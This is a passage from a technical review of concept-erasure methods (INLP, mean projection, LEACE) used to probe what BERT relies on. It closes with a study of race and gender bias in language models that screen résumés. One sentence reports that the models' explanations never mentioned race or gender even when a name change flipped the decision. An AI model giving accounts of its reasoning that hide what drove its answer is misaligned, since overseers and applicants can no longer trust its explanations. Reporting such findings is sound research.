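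We can learn very little from the 87-point loss for dependency labels, although it is the largest in the table. INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random already reduced accuracy to 12.3 percent. Only the remaining gap of 5.3 points could be due to dependency labels in particular. Gold labels brought accuracy back to 73.8 percent, which Elazar and colleagues take as a sign that INLP had also removed unrelated features. Even this partial recovery is hard to attribute to the labels alone, because 41 labels are far too few to pick out one word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The retrained output must also have used information in the remaining directions. Dependency information may be important for word prediction, but this experiment barely supports that conclusion.

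Fine parts of speech fall in between. Removing them lowered accuracy by 44 points more than random removal did, but supplying the gold labels brought it back to only 92.7 percent. Coarse labels, which contain less information, restored more. INLP must therefore have removed something besides parts of speech. The 44-point gap may also be unstable. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random removal did more damage than INLP for this property.

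Phrase boundaries are the main example of a property that can be decoded but is apparently not used. Probes detected them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, about 25 points above the majority rate, yet removing them slightly raised word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also measured how much the probabilities of all words changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.01 for both phrase boundaries and random removal, compared with 3.21 for coarse parts of speech. The final step seems not to use phrase boundaries, at least when BERT can see the word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used them.

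### Does a more accurate probe mean a more important property?

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no relation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). But with only six properties, only a very strong relation would have been significant at the usual 5 percent level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89.

The result also depends on how one measures decodability and importance. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because most words are not part of a name, so a probe that always predicts "none" is right 86.1 percent of the time. Ranking the properties by how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common label gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy. Using the original probe accuracies, but counting only the loss beyond that from random removal, gives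 0.58. Neither figure is reliable with so few properties, but they are enough reason not to conclude that decodability and importance are unrelated. The phrase-boundary results better support the narrower claim that a model need not use what a probe can decode.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for a similar relation across 32 language models. They trained probes to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from each model's activations, and measured how often the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant. The accuracy of their standard probe explained about 5 percent of the variation in overall scores and less than 1 percent of the variation in subject-verb agreement scores, and neither relation was statistically significant.

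The one exception was agreement between words such as *herself* and the nouns they refer to, where the probe explained 27 percent of the variation. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because a control probe trained on word meanings was highly correlated with the grammatical test on irregular word forms. Their study is a much larger test than a comparison of six properties, but it involves no intervention. All 32 models might use their encoding of grammatical structure and still differ in their scores for other reasons.

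### Results for masked words

When the word BERT has to predict is in its input, it can succeed largely by copying. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with each target word masked, a setup closer to BERT's training task.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
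| Dependency labels | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Fine parts of speech | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 59.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 | 66.5 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| Phrase ends | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

Coarse parts of speech and named entities again matter much more than random directions. For dependency labels, the listed number of directions (the number of rounds multiplied by the number of labels) is larger than the number of dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. INLP and random removal led to exactly the same accuracy and divergence, presumably because both had deleted everything and BERT made the same prediction for every word, so this result provides no evidence about dependency labels.

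Phrase boundaries seem to matter more when words are masked. Removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal, and changed the word probabilities about three times as much. The effect is small and the study reports no margin of error, but it suggests that the finding for unmasked words may not carry over to the task BERT was trained on.

The results with gold labels are also harder to interpret when the word is masked, because the labels give BERT information it would otherwise have to guess. Knowing that the missing word is a preposition would help any model, which is why accuracy with coarse labels rose to 66.5 percent, above the original 57.0. Exceeding the original accuracy therefore does not show that INLP removed only the intended property. Fine labels are more informative, yet accuracy with them reached only 59.5 percent, so INLP must again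 have removed other useful information.

### The damage to function words

The loss for coarse parts of speech varies greatly between kinds of words. The next table gives BERT's accuracy on masked words from eight of the 12 categories.

| Category of the masked word | Before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 4.3 | 72.9 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 16.6 | 83.5 |
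| Particle | 96.4 | 18.7 | 95.7 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 33.2 | 61.9 |
| Preposition or postposition | 73.8 | 37.9 | 72.2 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 35.0 | 44.9 |
| Adjective | 46.4 | 34.6 | 42.6 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 34.3 | 38.9 |

Removing grammatical information damaged BERT's predictions of function words, such as *and*, *the* and *to*, far more than its predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives. BERT lost 95 percent of its correct answers for conjunctions and 80 percent for determiners, but only 20 percent for nouns. Random removal also produced about half of the loss for nouns. A plausible reason for the greater damage to function words is that they belong to small, closed categories. Identifying the missing word as a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, while identifying it as a noun leaves thousands. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found the greatest damage among function words.

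The errors fit this explanation. In some of the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final* after the removal. Among 12,700 masked determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times (31 percent) after it.

In a further experiment, Elazar and colleagues used 60 rounds of INLP to remove only the distinction between one part-of-speech category and all the others. Removing the distinction between determiners and other words lowered overall accuracy from 57.0 to 51.0 percent, and doing the same for punctuation lowered it to 53.1 percent. For nouns and verbs, accuracy fell only to 55.8 and 55.6 percent, slightly below the random controls, which ranged from 56.1 to 56.5 percent. BERT therefore relies much more on some part-of-speech distinctions than on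 others.

General word prediction is thus a rather insensitive test, because a model can predict many words without using the property being studied. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should choose a task that a model can't solve without that property. They used INLP to remove grammatical number from BERT's representations and measured subject-verb agreement. Agreement got worse, which is strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of number. They also found that BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, so a single probe for number might miss an encoding that BERT uses.

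### Information that survives removal

INLP removes only information that a linear probe can decode. In the study of word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. Another type of non-linear classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues tried did no better than chance.

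BERT's predictions show that information about parts of speech survived as well. After INLP was used to remove coarse parts of speech, no linear probe could identify them with much more than 32 percent accuracy, yet BERT still predicted 61.9 percent of the unmasked words correctly. Knowing that a word is *the* is enough to know that it is a determiner, so the edited activations must have contained enough information to determine the part of speech in most cases.

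Later layers can make removed information linearly decodable again. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech at one layer, then trained new probes on every later layer. When BERT could see the words, removal in one of the first seven layers lowered accuracy in later layers by only 5.7 to 12.7 points. Removal in the second half of the network lowered it by 16.6 to 46.4 points. Since later layers receive only the edited activations, the information they recovered must have survived in some non-linear form. Some of it may also have come from the special markers at the start and end of each text, which the researchers left unedited.

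After part-of-speech information was removed at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 percent accuracy on masked words, not far above the majority rate of 31.8 percent. BERT was therefore much less able to rebuild the part of speech of a masked word than of a visible one.

If a model can restore a property after its removal, an unchanged output does not show that the property is unnecessary. A drop in accuracy does not show that the model used the property either, because INLP may have caused the drop by also removing correlated features. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that what they removed only approximates the property. They also decline to rank the properties by importance, because INLP removed very different numbers of directions for each.

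### The dispute over BERT's "pipeline"

Older language-processing systems often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled the parts of speech, the next worked out the sentence structure, and later ones dealt with meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, proposed that BERT's layers follow a similar order. They trained a series of probes for each task, giving each probe access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each additional layer improved the score. They summarised the result as an expected layer:

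expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Here Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ. If layers 1, 2 and 3 improve the score by 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 3)/10 = 1.5. In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependency labels, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference, which links expressions that refer to the same thing. The 12-layer version showed the same general order.

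The order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled *toronto* as a city. They relabelled it as a sports team only after labelling it as the one being beaten, so its semantic role seems to have been settled before its entity type, which is a simpler decision.

Elazar and colleagues tested the pipeline account by removing properties from one layer at a time and measuring word prediction at the end. When BERT could see the words, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered accuracy by 41.0 points, although the pipeline account would place parts of speech near the beginning. Removing named entity information also did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered accuracy by 31.1 points. They consider the named entity result consistent with the pipeline.

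For masked words, however, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, named entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. A linear probe could accurately decode a masked word's part of speech only towards the last layers, so BERT seems to depend on this information well before the probe can easily decode it.

The two studies conflict less than it seems, because a property can be decodable in an early layer and still have its main effect on the output later. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how a model uses it. The peak at layer 11 is also ambiguous. BERT has nine layers left to recover the lost information after an edit at layer 3, but only one after an edit at layer 11. Removal may therefore do more damage at layer 11 partly because BERT has little chance to recover, even if earlier layers use parts of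 speech just as much.

Other researchers have questioned the order the probes found. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, noted that some tasks involve words that are further apart, and that longer distances tend to require higher layers. When they compared examples of similar length, dependency labels had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range. But the order reversed if all the dependency examples spanned at least nine words and all the named-entity examples only three to five. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original probes and concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support".

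Penn has since returned to the question with evidence that partly supports a pipeline. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, studied activations whose direction predicts the length of the other activations in the text. They call a token a repelling magnet if activations that point the same way as its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT and four other models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the repelling magnets were mostly function words.

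Liu and colleagues then took versions of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech or to classify text as positive or negative, and set the activations of strong magnets to zero. At layer 1, this reduced tagging accuracy to 6.8 percent and sentiment accuracy to 61.1 percent, compared with 74.0 and 77.9 percent when they zeroed the same number of random tokens. At layer 12, removing attracting magnets reduced sentiment accuracy to 69.6 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for random tokens, while tagging accuracy remained at 90.2 percent.

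The evidence that tagging doesn't depend on late layers is weaker than the evidence that it depends on early ones. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was the same 94.9 percent whether the researchers removed magnets or random tokens, which suggests that the tagging model had few or no strong magnets there to remove. The experiment shows that tagging depends on certain words in the early layers, but not whether it depends on the grammatical information in their activations, because setting a token's activation to zero deletes everything about that word, including its meaning and position.

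## Repeating amnesic probing with more precise removal

The first amnesic probing study showed little about dependency labels, because INLP deleted nearly all of BERT's directions. Removing that many directions ruins word prediction no matter which ones are chosen, so neither control can isolate the effect of the labels.

INLP needs so many directions partly because of the classifier it trains. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain that a support vector machine finds the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends mostly on the activations near that gap. Projecting along that direction can leave most of the two classes separated, and INLP then has to train another classifier. Its later projections are hardly targeted. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with a single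 well-chosen projection and then applied random ones, the overall effects matched INLP's.

Amnesic probing can still work when INLP removes many directions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied INLP to small models trained on simple sequence tasks, such as tracking whether a string of binary digits has so far contained an odd number of 1s. On two of three tasks, deleting up to 100 of 128 directions reduced most models' above-chance accuracy by at least 78 percent, while deleting as many random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent. On the third task, which involves counting open brackets, random removal reduced it by 31 to 64 percent. The test works only if the model still functions after random removal, and BERT did not in the dependency-label experiment.

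### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection as an alternative. It calculates the average activation of each class and deletes the direction that connects the averages. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂:

d = μ₁ − μ₂

h_new = h − (d·h)d / ‖d‖²

This is the same projection as in INLP, except that d replaces the probe's weights w. Every activation contributes to d, not just those near the boundary, and the two classes have the same mean after the edit. Mean projection needed one projection to remove gender from word vectors, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

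With more than two classes, each class supplies one direction, which runs from the mean of all other activations to the mean of that class. Dependency labels have 41 classes, so mean projection removes 41 directions instead of more than 700. (One of the 41 is redundant, because the other 40 determine it.)

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear removal succeeds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Removal succeeds if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average penalty than a constant prediction, which ignores the activation. The result holds for every convex penalty, including the logarithmic one used to train probes.

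The first half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean. If the penalty is convex, variation around that average cannot lower the expected penalty. The classifier therefore does no better than it would if every activation were equal to its class mean. If all the class means are the same, the classifier would then receive the same vector every time, so a constant prediction would do just as well.

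The guarantee covers a probe's penalty but not its accuracy. Suppose three nouns have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, while three verbs all have the value 0. Both means are 0, but a cut-off at −0.5 sorts five of the six words correctly. Training a logistic probe would not find this cut-off, because its penalty is lowest when it ignores the activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures that rank examples by their score. Outliers like the noun at 2 are also the main weakness of mean projection, since a few can pull a mean away from most of its class.

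Mean projection satisfies the guarantee, but it can change activations more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit that satisfies it:

h_new = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all activations. The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling them so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the labels. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation. Researchers can calculate these matrices directly from means and covariances, without training a series of classifiers.

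Among all edits that multiply activations by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change that satisfies the guarantee. This holds even if some dimensions count more than others in measuring the change. But a small change to an activation can still have a large effect on the output if the model is sensitive to that change.

### A worked example

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four activations of two numbers each. The label is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the second number is the first number plus the label. The plural mean is (0, 1) and the singular mean is (0, −1), so d = (0, 2). The table adds the result of INLP's first projection.

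| Label | Original | After INLP's first projection | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plural | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Singular | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

INLP's first classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which gives the label exactly. Deleting that direction disables the classifier but leaves the class means at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A cut-off at 1 still sorts three of the four words correctly. A second projection would set every activation to (0, 0), an average squared change of 3.

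Mean projection removes the label in one step by setting the second number to 0. This also deletes information about the first number, which the second number partly duplicates. LEACE keeps that part. For two classes, its formula simplifies to:

h_new = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, here with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so dᵀΣ⁻¹ is (−2, 2) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d is 4. For the activation (1, 2), the fraction is (−2 + 4)/4 = 0.5, and subtracting 0.5d = (0, 1) leaves (1, 1). Both methods move activations along d, but LEACE uses the best linear probe to determine how far.

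### The 2025 rerun on BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment on three of the original six properties, using all three removal methods. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy when its input includes the word it has to predict. Without any intervention, accuracy is 94.1 percent.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | After removal | After random removal | With gold labels |
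|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Dependency labels | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Dependency labels | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |
| Fine parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 92.2 |
| Fine parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Coarse parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
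| Coarse parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| Coarse parts of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

With INLP, targeted removal did more damage than random removal only for coarse parts of speech. Random removal did more damage for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, so under the method's rule, these results provide no evidence that BERT uses either property.

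With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three properties, but much less than it had in 2021. Removing dependency labels left an accuracy of 7.1 percent that year, compared with 79.5 and 86.8 percent with these two methods.

The smaller damage does not seem to come from failing to remove linear information. After mean projection or LEACE, new linear probes identified dependency labels with 14.3 percent accuracy and fine parts of speech with 16 to 17 percent, both about three points above the majority rate. For coarse parts of speech, their accuracy was below the majority rate. A small excess is unsurprising because the guarantee applies to the probe's loss rather than its accuracy, and it holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the edit.

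The results for masked words follow the same pattern. BERT's original accuracy was 57.0 percent. Mean projection reduced it to 44.6 percent when removing dependency labels, 34.2 percent for fine parts of speech and 48.6 percent for coarse ones. LEACE reduced it to 48.2, 37.6 and 50.4 percent, respectively. The matching random removals all left accuracy at 56.5 percent or higher. With INLP, random removal again lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine parts of speech.

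### How much the two controls establish

In the gold-label control, accuracy recovered to almost 97 percent for every property after mean projection and LEACE. After INLP, it reached only 87.1 percent for dependency labels and 92.2 percent for fine-grained parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the two newer methods remove little besides the target property.

The comparison between methods supports them, but most of the recovery may come from retraining. To attach the labels, they had to change BERT's output step, and before retraining the changed model predicted only 0.1 to 5.9 percent of words correctly. As in the 2021 study, they did not retrain the model without labels for comparison. Since the model was retrained in the same way for all three methods, the lower scores after INLP still suggest that it destroyed information that neither the labels nor retraining could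 replace.

The random-direction control now has the opposite problem, because deleting 12 to 45 random directions barely affects BERT, and almost any targeted edit that matters at all will pass. The targeted edits also change the activations more than the random deletions do. Cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) between the original and edited activations was 0.83 after mean projection removed dependency labels, 0.92 after LEACE removed them, and 0.97 after the deletion of 41 random directions.

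A fairer control would match the size of the edit. In the study of sequence models, Jiang did this by choosing random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Deleting one such direction reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4 percent, so the size of the edit alone did little harm in those models. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not run this control on BERT.

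### What remains of the 2021 conclusions

The repeated experiments still support the claim that BERT uses coarse parts of speech, but the estimated effect is smaller. In 2021, targeted removal lowered word-prediction accuracy by 27.7 points more than random removal did. The difference is now 7.2 points with mean projection and 3.8 with LEACE. For fine parts of speech, it falls from 44.2 points to 28.5 and 23.1, respectively. The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech now depends on these newer methods, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not reproduce the original result with INLP.

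The evidence for dependency labels is now stronger, although the apparent effect is much smaller. In 2021, targeted removal lowered accuracy by only 5.3 points more than random removal. Mean projection and LEACE give differences of 14.5 and 6.9 points while leaving BERT mostly intact.

As in the original experiments, accuracy fell most on function words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information with mean projection lowered it by 67.7 points for determiners, 5.1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. Judging by the percentages, the sample appears to have included only 34 determiners and 117 nouns, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

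Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest named entities, phrase beginnings or phrase ends, because the original data were unavailable. They argue that retesting would have added little, since INLP had not given clear results for these properties. This is reasonable for phrase boundaries, whose removal did no harm when the word was not masked, but wrong for named entities, whose removal Elazar and colleagues found did far more damage than random removal. The named-entity result, one of the two clearest positive results of 2021, therefore still rests on INLP alone.

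The rerun also covers only one model, and the reported figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say their repeat runs gave similar results. They attribute the differences from the 2021 figures largely to randomness in INLP, which affects how many rounds it needs. They also recommend always running both controls with mean projection, in case outliers have distorted the class means.

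Belrose and colleagues had already repeated the part of the original study that removed coarse parts of speech from one layer at a time. With LEACE, the damage was slight until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the peak for visible words. With INLP, the damage was greatest at layer 6. Even after INLP had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, a linear probe could still identify parts of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

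Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer in turn, which stops later layers from making the property linearly decodable again. They tested this procedure, called concept scrubbing, on LLaMA and Pythia models with up to 30 billion parameters. In the smallest LLaMA model, removing part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. These models predict the next word, so reliance on parts of speech is not limited to BERT.

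The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. SAL, which removes the same directions as mean projection, raised the error in that model to 3.24 bits, worse than the 2.90 bits from guessing by word frequency alone. Even LEACE raised the error of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to 3.57 bits, compared with 2.66 bits from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequencies, so scrubbing must have disrupted something else.

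### When removing the answer changes nothing

Amnesic probing can't be independently checked using BERT's word predictions, because nobody knows how much those predictions should depend on parts of speech. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, chose a task where the relevant features are known. The model has to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single noun phrase. *I ate an apple* implies *I ate fruit*, but negation reverses the direction, so *I didn't eat fruit* implies *I didn't eat an apple*.

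The correct answer depends on two features: the relation between the phrases (whether the new phrase is more general, more specific or neither) and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of implication. Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to remove these features from the last activation before the classifier in five BERT and RoBERTa models. The table gives the results, in percent, for a RoBERTa model that did well on the task.

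| What INLP removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Direction of implication | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Both features | 64.5 | 20.5 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| The correct answer | 78.1 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |

By the original 2021 reasoning, these results would mean that the model uses neither feature and barely uses its own encoding of the answer. Rozanova and colleagues reject that conclusion. They suspect that INLP removed too little information, because features with only two or three values give it few directions to remove from a 1,024-dimensional activation, and the model may store the same information redundantly. Comparing against random removal can't reveal this problem, because deleting a few random directions has no effect either.

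The last row suggests a more specific problem. Rozanova and colleagues disregard nonlinear information because, they say, the final classification layer is linear. But if a linear layer still gets 78 percent of answers right, it is nearly a linear probe for the answer, and INLP was supposed to leave no linear probe that works. Either the classifier processes the activation nonlinearly or INLP's probes missed directions that the classifier uses. If the first explanation is right, mean projection and LEACE might fail here too. They would remove at most two dimensions for a feature with three values.

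Rozanova and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP's probes found and deletes everything else. If R is the projection onto all those directions together, the two edits are:

amnesic: h_new = h − Rh

mnestic: h_new = Rh

In the earlier example with w = (0.6, 0.8), the amnesic edit turned (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). The mnestic edit would keep the part that edit removed, (1.2, 1.6), so it tests whether the probe's directions are sufficient for the task, while amnesic probing tests whether they are necessary.

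This test gave more plausible results. Task accuracy rose steeply after the first few directions for the correct answer and for the two features combined, and almost as steeply for the relation between phrases. For the direction of implication, accuracy rose only slightly faster than with random directions, so the test does not show that the model uses that feature.

Mnestic results need careful comparison, because accuracy must eventually return to normal as the edit keeps more of the activation. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's original accuracy, while other random sets did far worse, so a single random baseline, as in the 2021 study, can be misleading. Keeping the probe's directions also does not isolate the feature, since they may carry other features that correlate with it.

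### Information that linear removal leaves behind

Two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that along some direction *the* has the value 1, *a* has the value −1 and all other words have the value 0. The determiners' mean is 0, the same as for the other words, so a linear probe learns nothing from this direction. A nonlinear probe that squares the value can identify both determiners perfectly. BERT's output step could also use the direction to predict *the* from positive values and *a* from negative ones. This helps explain how BERT can lose all linear information about parts of speech and still predict about nine in ten visible words.

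In experiments, such information often survives. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word vectors by mean projection, a nonlinear classifier still recovered it with 81.6 percent accuracy, not much less than Ravfogel and colleagues had found after INLP. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested INLP and four nonlinear methods on BERT activations. Even after the best of these, gender or race could still be decoded with accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance.

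Obliviator brought nonlinear classifiers close to chance by repeatedly transforming the activations to reduce any statistical dependence on the unwanted property. Its nonlinear transformations produce a new representation, which suits a classifier trained afterwards. Amnesic probing, however, has to return the edited activation to the original model, so Obliviator is not a direct replacement for LEACE.

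Nonlinear removal also lacks a general guarantee. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could encode a property like an encrypted message. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that several methods for removing quadratic information backfired, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a nonlinear method whose guarantees hold only under stated conditions on the whole population of data.

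Mean projection and LEACE do less collateral damage than INLP, but they may also leave more nonlinear information for the model to use. Either could explain their smaller losses. Jiang found a case where a model evidently did not need linear information at all. In one training run of a small Mamba model, which carries a running state like an LSTM, INLP removed 23 directions. A new probe for odd and even counts then reached only 51.4 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, but the model still solved the task as well as before.

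## Removing race and gender information from models that screen job applicants

The amnesic probing studies removed grammatical information from BERT to find out whether BERT uses it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used the same kind of removal to stop language models from favouring applicants of one race or gender when screening résumés. Correct behaviour is also easier to define in hiring than in word prediction, because a decision about a résumé should stay the same if only the applicant's name changes.

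### Résumés that differ only in name and pronouns

Karvonen and Marks used 120 real résumés from information technology workers, but left nine very long ones out of most runs. Each résumé appeared in four versions, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. For example, the same work history might belong to Tamika Williams (She/her) or Todd Baker (He/him). The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the applicant should get an interview. With 111 résumés, there are 222 decisions for each race and each gender, so one decision changes a group's interview rate by 0.45 percentage points.

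The study tested four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters) and commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The simple prompts contained little besides this instruction and the résumé. The realistic ones added a company's name and text from its careers page, and some also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants.

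With the simple prompts, the average race gap in the open models was below 2 points. When the prompts included details about Meta, Black applicants had higher interview rates than White ones in every model, by 2.1 to 11.6 points in the open models and by 6.6 to 8.9 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. Women had higher rates than men, usually by a smaller margin. Meta's page contains some language about diversity, but the gaps in the commercial models remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted that language.

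The anti-bias instructions did not prevent these gaps, and no wording was reliably best. In Mistral, the race gap was 4.1 points with an instruction that explicitly forbids favouring either side, and 14.9 points with an instruction to check for hidden assumptions. In the smaller Gemma-3 model, the gap was larger with the first instruction (9.9 points) than with the second (7.2 points). The published results include no run without an anti-bias instruction, so we can't tell whether the instructions reduced the gaps.

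Asking the models for a short explanation before the answer helped, but not reliably. With this request and the Meta details in the prompt, the race gap was 0.2 points in Gemini, 2.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 in GPT-4o. Adding the top-10-percent instruction raised the gaps to 7.2, 7.7 and 4.6 points, respectively. None of the explanations that Karvonen and Marks checked mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name.

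### Setting race and gender to a neutral value

The edit needs access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models. They looked for the race and gender directions in a different set of texts, 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which a language model had written for an earlier study. For race, they averaged the activations at each layer over all tokens, once for scenarios about White people and once for scenarios about Black people. If r₁ and r₂ are the two averages and σ lists the standard deviation of each entry, the direction is:

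u = (r₁ − r₂) / σ, rescaled to length 1

The division is entry by entry and gives less weight to entries that vary a lot. Next they calculated the point halfway between the two groups along this direction, and moved every activation to that point:

b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2

h_new = h − (h·u − b)u

They did the same for gender and applied both edits together at every layer and token, so later layers can't restore the information along the same directions.

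INLP and mean projection would set h·u to 0 instead of b. Suppose the two groups average 11 and 9 along u, so that b is 10. For an activation at 11, projecting to zero subtracts 11u, while setting h·u to b subtracts only u. Both edits give every activation the same value along u, so they hide the same information from a probe that reads that direction. But projecting to zero may move activations into a region where the model's ordinary activations never occur.

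This method is a form of affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) developed in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* to control whether models refuse requests. They point out that activations often lie far from zero, so zero is not a natural default. In one recurrent model, projecting to zero produced strings of random characters, while the affine edit produced fluent text. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers after projection to zero. As a reference point, Marshall and colleagues use the average activation for prompts without the behaviour, whereas Karvonen and Marks use the midpoint so that neither group is treated as the default.

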